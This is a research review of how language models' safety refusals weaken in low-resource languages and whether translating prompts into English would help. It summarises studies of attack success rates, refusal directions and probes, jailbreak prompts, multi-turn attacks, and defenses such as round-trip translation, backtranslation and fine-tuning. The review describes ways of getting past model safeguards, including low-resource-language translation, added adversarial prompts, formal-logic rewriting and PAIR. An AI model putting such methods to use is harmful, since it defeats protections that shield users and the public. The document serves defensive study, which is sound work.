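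Wang and colleagues found that models separated harmful prompts from harmless ones less cleanly in some other languages than in English. On a clustering score where higher values mean cleaner separation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. Harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the harmful and harmless clusters. Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set, behaved differently. Llama 3.1 complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, against 2% in English. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

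### How the signal fades

Testing only Yoruba could not show whether low-resource languages in general behave this way. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) covered 18 languages in four tiers, from English and Spanish in Tier 1 to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guarani and Javanese in Tier 4. It paired 385 harmful AdvBench prompts with similarly worded harmless ones and tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

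On translated prompts, Llama 3.1's attack success rate rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4, reaching 97% for Zulu and 100% for Yoruba. Any answer other than a refusal counts as a success here, even a useless one. By that rule, GPT-4's 53% for Zulu in 2023 would have been 83%. All three models mostly refused in Tiers 1 and 2, but refusals dropped sharply in Tier 3, which includes Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili.

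Ifebi and colleagues then trained a probe for each language, a simple classifier that uses only the model's activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes reached at least 0.85 in Tiers 1 to 3. The models had therefore encoded a difference between harmful and harmless Hindi or Turkish prompts, yet they often failed to refuse the harmful ones. The researchers call this subthreshold activation, which is the Swahili case in the toy example. In Tier 4 the activations contained less information about whether a prompt was harmful, and for Yoruba and Zulu the probes came close to chance in the later layers.

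Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the directions that represent harmfulness in English and those that represent it in each other language. At 0 degrees the directions would coincide, and at 90 degrees a harmful prompt in the other language would cause no shift along the English ones. The angles were 40 to 65 degrees in Tier 1 and 85 to 90 degrees in Tier 4. Different methods may explain why Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel directions in the earlier study. They compared average differences between prompts, while Ifebi and colleagues compared the directions that trained classifiers relied on, and a classifier can often use several directions equally well.

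A probe can succeed even if the model does not use the information the probe detects. Each harmful prompt differed from its harmless partner mainly in the harmful phrase, so a probe could partly be detecting vocabulary. The study is also correlational, because it did not change activations to see whether refusals returned.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English signal survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the arrow from harmless to harmful prompts in each language and took the part that points along the English arrow:

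retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

A share of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in the language push the model towards refusal as strongly as English ones. The share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, the exception being Swahili in Llama, at 27%. For direct translations, it was negative in half of the combinations. The shares barely changed when native speakers rewrote the prompts to suit local culture, so stilted translation is an unlikely cause.

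The main shares come from one middle layer of each model, which may understate the signal. Ivanova (2026) found in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that the Bashkir refusal direction was almost at a right angle to the English one at the layer normally used, but aligned better with it several layers later. Models also split Amharic script into many fragments, which could distort the measurements.

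Ivanova also tested how far the English direction could restore refusals in Qwen2.5 14B. In Belarusian, adding it cut compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, the two languages with the least data, compliance was still 41% and 43%, down from 88% and 92%. The test covered only one model and used machine-translated prompts, but the pattern matches Yoruba's.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide further causal evidence in *Who Bridges Safety?*. They traced chains of neurons that become active together when a model refuses, and found that each language's set partly overlaps with the English set. Disabling only the shared part in Qwen3 8B raised attack success on translated AdvBench prompts from 33% to 92%, while disabling the same number of random connections had no effect. Before any connections were disabled, refusals were also more common in languages with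 more overlap. Refusals in other languages thus depend heavily on neuron chains that the model also uses in English, and prompts in weaker languages activate those chains less reliably.

### What each cause means for translation

Zhang and colleagues blame missing refusals in the answer language, while the studies of activations find a weak signal at the end of the prompt. Both can be true, because an instruction to answer in Javanese is part of the prompt and can change that signal.

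Zhang and colleagues also examined which words Llama 3 ranked as most likely to start its answer. For Swahili and Javanese, English refusal words such as "sorry" were among the top candidates about four times as often when an English prompt included an instruction to answer in that language as when the prompt was translated into it. The prompt's language appears to affect how strongly the model leans towards refusing, and the answer's language appears to affect how easily that leaning becomes an actual refusal, so I would not name a single cause.

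For languages such as Hindi or Turkish, where the model encodes the harm but refuses too rarely, translating the prompt should strengthen the harm signal. Design (b) would then recover part of the protection the model has in English, and design (c) would also use the language in which the model has been trained most to refuse. That addition seems to provide most of the benefit in Llama 3 and DeepSeek but a modest amount in the commercial models.

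In the lowest-resource languages, the model may not understand the request at all. Nawal and colleagues asked models to write English summaries of harmful requests. Four small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal in 99% of English requests but in only 10% to 48% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. A separate translator can help if it handles the language better than the chat model does, but self-translation, design (d), cannot.

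Guard-only translation, design (a), changes nothing inside the chat model, so any request that the guard misses produces the same weak signal as before.

Translation also has to cover the harmful part of the message. In *Minionese*, translating only the harmful phrase of an English prompt into Zulu succeeded 85% of the time against Llama 3.1, and writing Korean prompts in Latin letters succeeded 99% of the time. Language detectors handle both kinds of message badly, so a pipeline might pass them on untranslated.

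## How much could translation reduce attack success in recent models?

Translating a request into English can make a model no safer than it already is in English. If a model gives harmful answers to 50% of harmful requests in Telugu and to 6% of the same requests in English, a perfect translator would lower the rate to 6%. Translation doesn't help if the two rates are equal, and it makes the model less safe if the English rate is higher. Recent studies have found all three cases.

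### The limit, with and without translation errors

Let A_L be the attack success rate in language L and A_E the rate in English. Then

largest possible gain = A_L − A_E

The limit applies to the full English pivot, design (c), where the model receives and answers in English. Design (b) may achieve less, because the model still answers in the user's language. The limit also excludes the effect of guard models, which can block a request even if the chat model would have answered it.

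Real translators make mistakes. If they mistranslate a share m of the requests, and attacks succeed on those at a rate A_M, then

rate after translation = (1 − m) · A_E + m · A_M

The Telugu figures above come from Atil and colleagues, who sent 200 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B and got 100 harmful answers in Telugu and 12 in English. Suppose a translator gets 20 of the 200 wrong. At the English rate, the 180 good translations would produce about 11 harmful answers. The other 20 could have several different outcomes.

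| What happens to the 20 mistranslated requests | Harmful answers in total | Rate after translation (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm disappears from all of them | 10.8 | 5.4 | 44.6 |
| The model answers half, as it did in Telugu | 20.8 | 10.4 | 39.6 |
| The model answers all of them | 30.8 | 15.4 | 34.6 |

In the top row, the attack success rate falls slightly below the English rate. This drop is not an added benefit of the defense, because a translator that garbles harmful requests will also garble harmless ones.

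With a gap this wide, translation errors hardly matter. Even if every mistranslated request got a harmful answer, the translator would have to fail on 47% of requests before translation did worse than no translation. A narrow gap leaves almost no room for error. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 8% of the same requests in Bengali and 4% in English, so on the same pessimistic assumption, a 4% error rate would cancel the whole gain.

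### Plain requests

Atil and colleagues tested six models in ten languages. The table shows their HarmBench results for English and the three low-resource languages, with no jailbreak text added. The last column gives the largest possible gain, averaged across those three languages.

| Model | English (%) | Bengali (%) | Swahili (%) | Telugu (%) | Average possible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
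| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | +43.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 | +28.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 | +26.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 | +24.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | +1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 | −2.7 |

Translation could reduce attack success a lot in all four open models, and not only in low-resource languages. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 46.5% of requests in Turkish and 42.5% of those in Korean.

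Translation could barely reduce attack success in the two commercial models, because neither shows a clear gap between languages on plain requests. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3 harmful answers in Bengali and 12 in English, but this difference disappeared on AdvBench, where its rates were 0.8% in Bengali and 0.4% in English. GPT-4o's 4-point gap between Bengali and English amounts to only eight answers, and its AdvBench rates stayed below 1% in every language.

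The size of the gap depends heavily on the test, even for a single model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also ran HarmBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 75 that the model could attempt in all six languages tested. The rate of harmful answers was zero in English and 9.3% across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. In Bengali and Swahili it was 10.7%, where Atil and colleagues had measured 54% and 45%. The choice of requests probably explains part of the difference, since the smaller study included some that come with background text and Atil and colleagues used only self-contained ones. For these two languages, Atil and colleagues' results suggest that translation could prevent harmful answers to 39% to 48% of such requests, while the smaller study's results suggest only about 11%.

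### Requests with a jailbreak prompt added

An attacker can also exploit the language gap alongside other methods. Atil and colleagues repeated the test with a fixed adversarial prompt, a block of text with rules meant to stop a model from refusing. Its designers had tuned it against GPT-4o.

| Model | English (%) | Bengali (%) | Swahili (%) | Telugu (%) | Average possible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
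| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 82.0 | 37.5 | 38.5 | +37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5 | 87.5 | 85.5 | 81.5 | +37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 47.5 | 16.0 | +25.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 71.0 | −18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 60.0 | −23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 58.0 | −27.0 |

When an adversarial prompt is added, the order nearly reverses. The three smallest models, which translation could help a lot on plain requests, now give harmful answers almost every time in English. Translating a Telugu attack on Qwen2.5 7B into English would raise its success from 58% to 99%. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow the tricks in such prompts better in languages they know well.

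GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 resist the adversarial prompt in English much more often than in Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. Sonnet refused or deflected every request in English but gave harmful answers to almost half in Swahili. A test with plain requests would have missed this gap, so a low attack success rate on plain requests is weak evidence that a model doesn't need the defense.

Another attack in the same study rewrites the request as a formula in formal logic. Overall, this attack succeeded most often in English. Its success rate against GPT-4o was about 60% in English, Bengali and Swahili, and its rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 74% in English, compared with 30% to 42% in the three low-resource languages. Translation would help hardly any model other than Claude Sonnet 4, for which the rate was 29.5% in Swahili and 6% in English.

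### Models that are less safe in English

A much larger study found that models can be less safe in English than in other languages, even without added jailbreak text. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent the MultiJail prompts to 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They tested most models at four levels of output randomness, for a total of 61 configurations, and ran each prompt ten times per configuration, which produced 1.9 million answers.

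A plain success rate mixes up several causes, so the researchers borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. An exam score depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and the method estimates the two separately. Here the model is the student, the harmful prompt is the question, and a safe answer counts as correct:

P(safe answer) = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

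- θ is the model's general robustness, and δ adjusts it for the language.
- β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language across all prompts.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ turns the result into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%.

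If α is 1 and θ − β is 2, the model has an 88% chance of answering safely in English. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of 0.5, that chance falls to 82%. If the prompt also has a τ of 2 in Swahili, the chance falls to 38%.

The method can separate these terms because every model gets the same prompts. When most models fail on a prompt in Swahili but handle it in English, that prompt's τ goes up. When one model fails on everything, its θ goes down. The researchers also picked 40 prompts whose difficulty varied little between languages to keep the scale fixed.

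δ, γ and τ are zero in English by definition, so a perfect translation would remove all three. That would lower attack success if together they make the model less safe, and raise it if they make the model safer.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest rate of harmful answers of all ten languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Many configurations are the same model at another setting, but the share was about the same with one setting per model (6 of 16). On a different set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, and those 22 included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. So English is fairly often the least safe language, but which models this applies to depends partly on the prompts.

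Only Grok had a reversal large enough to matter much in practice. Its average attack success rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali, so perfect translation would have raised it by 7 to 10 percentage points. DeepSeek's rate was about 3% overall, which leaves little room for a gain or a loss.

The researchers checked whether Grok looked safer in Bengali merely because it didn't understand the question. GPT-4.1 mini flagged a failure to understand the language in 2.2% of answers in the three low-resource languages, and in 4% for Javanese. Excluding those answers changed each rate by less than one percentage point. The researchers also read 300 answers from configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed help in English but short refusals in the low-resource languages. They have no explanation for Grok's behavior.

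Averages also hide differences between prompts. Of the prompts outside the 40 anchor prompts, 44% were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Translation would thus help with some requests and hurt with others, even where the average shows no gain.

#### How much bad translation contributes

Some of the gap could come from bad translations of the test prompts. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although bad translations did matter for some of the most extreme cases. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and marked 40 as poor or unintelligible and another 66 as having noticeable problems. Native speakers had also translated these prompts, so a translation service may well do worse.

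One Bengali prompt, for example, asked about warming up a car where the English original asked about hot-wiring one. The original still counts towards A_E, but a translation pipeline would receive only the Bengali prompt and translate it into a question about warming up a car. For prompts like this, translation cannot recover the difference between the two measured rates.

### Conversations over several turns

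The attacks described so far each used a single message. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, also tested conversations in which the attacker spreads the harmful goal over several messages. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu.

Single requests mostly failed. The test used 47 MultiJail prompts, chosen for the quality of their Google Translate translations. Only DeepSeek had an attack success rate above 10%, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model's rate was lowest in English, so translating prompts into English could still have helped a little, but the differences between languages were small enough to be due to chance.

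Marx and Dunaiski describe this as a steep fall from 83% for ChatGPT in Swahili in 2023. That comparison seems mistaken, because Deng and colleagues measured 7.9% for plain Swahili requests and found rates around 80% only after adding a jailbreak instruction. The new results do not show that plain Swahili requests have become less effective on this dataset.

The researchers started with 537 conversations in which the attack had already succeeded in English and kept 55 that translated well. They first sent machine translations of the attacker's messages. Then native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, for up to ten messages.

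| Language | Machine-translated messages (%) | Possible gain (points) | Human attackers (%) | Possible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | | 88.1 | |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | −3.4 | 89.4 | +1.3 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | −10.4 | 63.3 | −24.7 |
| Zulu | 49.1 | −23.6 | 61.7 | −26.3 |
| Xhosa | 45.7 | −27.0 | 58.0 | −30.0 |

Translating these conversations into English would have made most of them more successful. The difference between English and the other languages is probably exaggerated, because the collection contains only conversations that had worked in English. Still, when attacks on a model succeed 73% of the time in English, translation can provide very little protection.

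Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether such attacks succeed in low-resource languages. Models did give more nonsense answers in Xhosa and Zulu, which fits. The evidence from the human attackers is weaker than it looks, though. Their success rate was 12.3 points higher in Xhosa and 12.7 points higher in Zulu, but it was also 15.3 points higher in English, where there was nothing to translate. The native speakers could adapt to the model's answers, and that alone might account for the increase. (The paper's conclusion gives the increases as 28.6% and 30.6%. Those figures match neither the points in its results table nor the relative increases, which are 27% and 26%.)

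### Newer models

Developers publish little that would settle the question for their latest models. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave harmless answers to 97.8% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. None of these is a low-resource language.

The best evidence comes from TukaBench, a set of African-language tests by Akinode and colleagues. One part has 100 existing English prompts that people translated without changing their Western setting. Another has 343 prompts about local institutions and conflicts, which Nigerian writers composed in English and native speakers then adapted to each language. The table compares English with the average of seven African languages.

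| Model | Western prompts, English (%) | African languages (%) | Possible gain (points) | Local prompts, English (%) | African languages (%) | Possible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0 | 32.1 | +30.1 | 22.7 | 29.7 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0.0 | 19.3 | +19.3 | 22.2 | 19.8 | −2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 18.3 | +11.3 | 23.3 | 21.8 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.0 | 7.6 | +6.6 | 19.2 | 13.6 | −5.6 |
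| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0 | 4.4 | +2.4 | 19.8 | 12.2 | −7.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0 | 2.9 | +1.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 | +3.4 |
| Grok-4.3 | 10.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 | 23.6 | 16.9 | −6.7 |

On the Western prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a gap as large as those of the older open models. In Yoruba it gave harmful answers to 58% of requests that it almost always refused in English. Claude Opus 4.8 has almost no gap.

For most models, translating the local prompts into English could reduce attack success little or not at all, because the models handled these prompts badly in English too. This is partly a selection effect, since the researchers had dropped prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused. But the possible reduction was also smaller when they adapted the 100 Western prompts to African settings without that filter, falling from 30 points to 21 for Haiku and from 19 to 8 for DeepSeek. Most studies in this field translate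 Western prompts, so they probably overstate how much the defense could help with requests that people in these countries would write.

The rates in African languages may also be too low. The AI judge agreed with native speakers on 80% of labels in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. In a sample of 50 prompts per language, native speakers labelled 26% of GPT-5.2's answers harmful. That is far more than the judge found in the full test, although the mix of prompts differed. If the judge misses more harmful answers in African languages than in English, the real gaps between them are wider.

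A good translation would barely change the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 5, but it would turn many off-target answers into proper refusals. Across all the harmful prompts in the main comparison, the model gave harmful answers about equally often in English (9.4%) and in African languages (10.8%). It refused 83% of the prompts in English but only 63% in African languages, where it gave many more off-target answers.

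Neuwinger and colleagues report attack success rates for recent open models, averaged over up to 60 languages. On HarmBench, the rate for Olmo 3.1 32B rose from 0% in English to 13.7% in translation. Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-OSS 20B stayed below 1% in both. Llama 3.3 70B was less safe in English, at 13.0% compared with 5.3% in translation. These comparisons are less controlled than the others because the researchers replaced the harmful terms in each prompt as well as translating it. The averages could also hide large gaps in the languages where the models are weakest.

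### Which models still have a gap to close

For plain requests, translation would most help models that refuse reliably in English and write other languages well enough to be harmful in them, but have not learned to refuse in them. The open Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models fit this description, as do Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-3.2 and, to a lesser degree, Olmo 3.1. Even recent or commercial models can therefore refuse less reliably in other languages than in English. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 27B have so little to gain that an ordinary rate of translation errors could cancel the benefit. For the Grok models tested, translation would more likely do harm than good.

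Against attackers who add a jailbreak prompt, translation is most promising for models that resist the same prompt in English, as Claude Sonnet 4 did. A small open model that complies with it 99% of the time in English needs another defense. To find out whether translation would help a particular model, an operator has to measure its attack success rates in both English and the original language, with and without added jailbreak text, and preferably with some requests that native speakers wrote themselves.

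## What reductions have experiments measured?

No published study appears to have tested the defense directly by machine-translating harmful prompts from low-resource languages into English, sending the translations to a chat model, and comparing the share of harmful answers with and without translation. In the closest experiments, researchers told the model to think in English, translated its answers before passing them to a filter, or translated English attacks into other languages and back. There is more evidence on fine-tuning, which provides a rough benchmark for translation.

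### The missing trial

*One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 jailbreak defenses, including its own. Only five focus on multilingual attacks. Four of the five retrain the chat model, and the fifth is a separate detector that reads prompts in their original language. None translates a prompt when the user sends it.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models*, also say that research on multilingual protection is limited. They compared their method with a written safety instruction, a filter for unusual text and an earlier way of tuning safety prompts. They did not test translation as a defense, although they used Google Translate to create their test prompts.

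Translation errors could affect the result of this experiment, as could having the model answer in the user's language, which many pipelines still do. Researchers may have skipped it because they expected a good translator to restore prompts that began in English. The closest substitute is the test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, which gave models the original English prompts and so shows what a perfect translator could achieve.

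MultiJail would make a proper trial easy to run, because its prompts already exist in English and nine other languages. A researcher could compare four conditions: the prompt in its original language, a machine translation answered in that language, a machine translation answered in English, and the English original. The difference between the last two would show how much translation errors matter. The trial would also need harmless prompts to measure the defense's drawbacks for ordinary users.

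### Translating the answers for a filter

*Obscure but Effective* (2026), a study of attacks in classical Chinese, added an external translator to a system with a working chat model, but to translate the model's answers, not the prompts. Models read classical Chinese well, but safety training rarely covers it. The study used 50 AdvBench requests and a guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B. In some conditions, a language model translated each answer into modern Chinese and then into English before it went to the guard model. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

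| What the guard read | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no guard) | 100 | 100 |
| Original answer | 36 | 24 |
| Translated answer | 26 | 22 |
| Original prompt and original answer | 28 | 22 |
| Original prompt and translated answer | 20 | 20 |

Most of the reduction came from the guard alone, without translation. Translating the answers stopped another four or five attacks on DeepSeek-Reasoner and one on Gemini, out of 50, which is weak evidence of a benefit. The experiment did not measure how often the guard blocked harmless answers. It also could not show whether translation makes a chat model refuse more often, because the model always received the prompt in classical Chinese.

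### Telling the model to think in English

The best-known result for working through English comes from *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced XSafety, a benchmark with 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages. Professional translators corrected a first version from Google Translate. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English prompts and to an average of 15.9% in the other nine languages. Bengali had the highest rate, at 37.4%.

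The researchers then added an instruction telling ChatGPT to think in English and answer in the original language. They tested it in four languages on three of XSafety's 14 categories: insults, crime, and ethics.

| Language | Unsafe answers before (%) | Unsafe answers after (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 13.0 | 2.7 | 79 |
| Chinese | 15.2 | 7.7 | 49 |
| French | 15.4 | 8.1 | 47 |
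| Japanese | 23.7 | 20.3 | 14 |
| Average | 16.8 | 9.7 | 42 |

Russian accounts for over a third of the total improvement. Across the other languages, the average falls from 18.1% to 12.0%, a reduction of about a third. The change in Japanese is small enough to be due to chance.

ChatGPT also judged the answers, after Google Translate had translated them into English. In a separate check, ChatGPT labelled 12.6% of its own Russian answers unsafe, while human annotators labelled 8.7% unsafe. An error of that size cannot explain the drop in Russian, but it could hide or exaggerate a change as small as the one in Japanese.

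The results don't show how much of the language gap the instruction closed, because they include no English rate for these three categories. The experiment also left out harmless prompts, as well as Bengali and Hindi, where ChatGPT had much more room to improve than in most other languages. It covered no low-resource languages, so the 42% reduction is a poor guide to what would happen in Zulu or Javanese.

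The instruction leaves the Russian text in place and relies on the model to understand it, whereas an external translator would replace the text with English. This makes the method a loose form of self-translation, design (d). GPT-3.5 had no separate reasoning stage, so it may not have translated anything. The instruction could just have made English-style refusals more likely. In the example from Wang, Tu and colleagues, the new answer opens with an apology, as the model's English refusals do.

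The instruction adds almost no overhead and needs no second system, but it produces no English text for a guard to check. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar instruction on small open models and found that it improved safety less than training did.

A related defense applies to requests disguised as computer code. *QueryAttack* (2025) reports that the attack was less successful on every model tested when the model restated the request in ordinary language before answering, though the reduction was slight on GPT-3.5.

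### Round-trip translation of English attacks

Translation can also weaken attacks written in English. In *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024), Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues used Google Translate to put English jailbreak prompts through three other languages in turn and then back into English, and gave the chat model only the final version. They chose non-Indo-European languages because they expected more distant languages to force more rewording.

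The main test used PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request and trying it on the target. The resulting prompts are readable English and hide the request behind a story or vague synonyms. On Vicuna, the attack success rate fell from 98% without the defense to 52% when prompts were translated into one other language and back, and to 26% when they were translated through three languages. Across Vicuna, GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, the three-language version stopped about 70% of the attacks on average. It also did better than having GPT-4 paraphrase the prompts.

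The defense seems to work because translation replaces unusual wording with common wording. In one example, translation changed "driving while under the influence" to "drunk driving", and GPT-4 no longer wrote the posts promoting it. The translated prompts were 6% to 7% shorter than the originals and had almost 20% fewer words outside a list of 3,000 common English words. Safety training probably includes many requests in common wording, so the model recognizes the harm more easily.

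Rewording also helps against attacks that append a string of apparent gibberish to the request. An algorithm picks the string for its effect on the model, and small changes can make it useless. Round-trip translation, which rewords the prompt, stopped over 70% of these attacks on Vicuna.

A translate-first pipeline would reword prompts in a similar way. When an attacker translates an English jailbreak into Telugu and the pipeline translates it back, the model receives a paraphrase that may work less well than the original. The limit in the previous section is based on success rates for the original English attacks, so it may understate how much translation can help against elaborately worded prompts. It should be about right for plain requests, which don't depend on their exact wording. Yung and colleagues tested only English prompts and left other languages to future work.

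The rewording also damages harmless prompts. GPT-4 solved 435 of 500 grade-school mathematics problems (87%) in their original wording but only 357 (71%) after the three-language round trip. Yung and colleagues call this a low impact, but it would be a large loss for a defense that processes every message. Mathematics is a harsh test, because one changed number or relation makes the answer wrong. This defense also translates the prompt four times, while a full English pivot translates it once. But the problems began as clean English, and the first translation out of a low-resource language may lose more than any of these four did.

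### Backtranslation, which uses no second language

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a quite different defense, despite the similar name. It uses "backtranslation" to mean guessing a prompt from its answer, whereas in translation research the word usually means translating a text back into its original language.

Their system, which can run entirely in English, first has the chat model answer the user's prompt but holds the answer back. A second language model reads the answer, without the prompt, and infers what the user must have asked. The system then sends this inferred request to the chat model. If the chat model refuses it, the system refuses the original prompt too; otherwise, the user gets the first answer unchanged. The inferred request tends to be short and direct because it comes from the answer and contains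 none of the attacker's wording.

The experiments are still useful for judging round-trip translation because they included a similar defense, in which GPT-3.5 paraphrases the prompt before the chat model reads it. They also compared attacks that could adapt to the defense with attacks that could not. PAIR either developed its prompts against the unprotected model, with the defense added afterwards, or tested and revised them against the protected system. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 50 AdvBench requests.

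| Model | No defense | Paraphrasing, attack not adapted | Paraphrasing, attack adapted | Backtranslation, attack not adapted | Backtranslation, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64 | 22 | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| Llama 2 13B | 36 | 10 | 46 | 2 | 6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92 | 20 | 96 | 6 | 44 |

Paraphrasing cut attack success on Vicuna from 92% to 20%, but attacks adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time. Backtranslation resisted adapted attacks better, perhaps because an attacker has less control over the model's answer than over the prompt.

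Yung and colleagues tested round-trip translation on finished attack prompts, so their 26% figure is for attackers who don't adapt to the defense. A persistent attacker would probably do much better. The same applies to a public chatbot that first translates prompts into English, because an attacker can keep revising a Swahili jailbreak until its English translation works. The accidental weakening of jailbreak prompts by translation therefore helps against copied attacks but offers little protection against new ones.

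Wang, Bai and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harm. A lower threshold would raise every rate in the table.

### Fine-tuning as a yardstick

Deng and colleagues tested Self-Defence, their own fine-tuning method, on ChatGPT. They start with a few harmful and ordinary requests in English, each paired with a suitable answer. ChatGPT writes more pairs and translates them into the other languages, and the researchers then fine-tune it on all the examples. The test used only 50 English pairs, about 30% of them with harmful requests, and translation expanded the set to 500 pairs in ten languages.

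On plain MultiJail prompts, the average unsafe rate in the nine non-English languages fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. With the English jailbreak instruction added, it fell from 80.92% to 60.00%. A larger share of harmful requests in the training data made ChatGPT safer but less accurate on general multilingual questions. Deng and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because the refusals were too curt, and that fuller explanations would reduce it less.

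Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, report a much larger reduction. They fine-tuned Vicuna 7B on 100 English questions, half of which had drawn harmful answers, and on the same questions in eight other languages. For the questions the model had answered harmfully, the training data gave refusals. The average attack success rate across all nine languages fell from 61% to 2%, and the rate in Swahili fell from 92% to zero.

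Those results are probably too optimistic. The training questions came from the same dataset as the test, so the model had already been trained on some of the test questions or similar ones. The rate of zero in Swahili could also mean that the model had learned to refuse almost anything in Swahili. The researchers tested it on some harmless questions and found the answers accurate but shorter, but they didn't give figures by language.

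A more recent test started from a safer model. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on safety examples built from templates, then trained it further on pairs of better and worse answers. Its average attack success rate on the non-English MultiJail prompts fell from 3.3% to 0.9%.

Li, Xu and colleagues used a lighter method that doesn't change the model's weights. They trained a "soft" safety prompt, a set of numbers in the model's internal format that is placed before the user's message. On Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the average attack success rate across English, Danish, Korean, Greek and Irish from 17.4% to 2.0% on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests, and from 17.4% to 6.0% on 100 AdvBench requests. Nearly half of the attacks that still succeeded on AdvBench were in Irish, where the success rate fell from 57% to 14%. An ordinary written safety prompt did not help this model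 on either set.

These studies did not test translation, but most report how often the untreated model failed in English, which is roughly the lowest failure rate a full English pivot could achieve. The next table compares that rate with the results of training. The "before" and "after" averages exclude English.

| Remedy and model | Harmful prompts | Before (%) | After (%) | Untreated model in English (%) |
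|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Defence, ChatGPT | MultiJail | 10.2 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Self-Defence, ChatGPT | MultiJail with jailbreak instruction | 80.9 | 60.0 | 72.1 |
| Fine-tuning, Vicuna 7B | Li, Shi and colleagues' own set | 62.0 | 2.5 | 51.2 |
| Template training, Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | 3.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Soft safety prompt, Qwen2.5 7B | MaliciousInstruct | 19.8 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| Soft safety prompt, Qwen2.5 7B | AdvBench | 21.5 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

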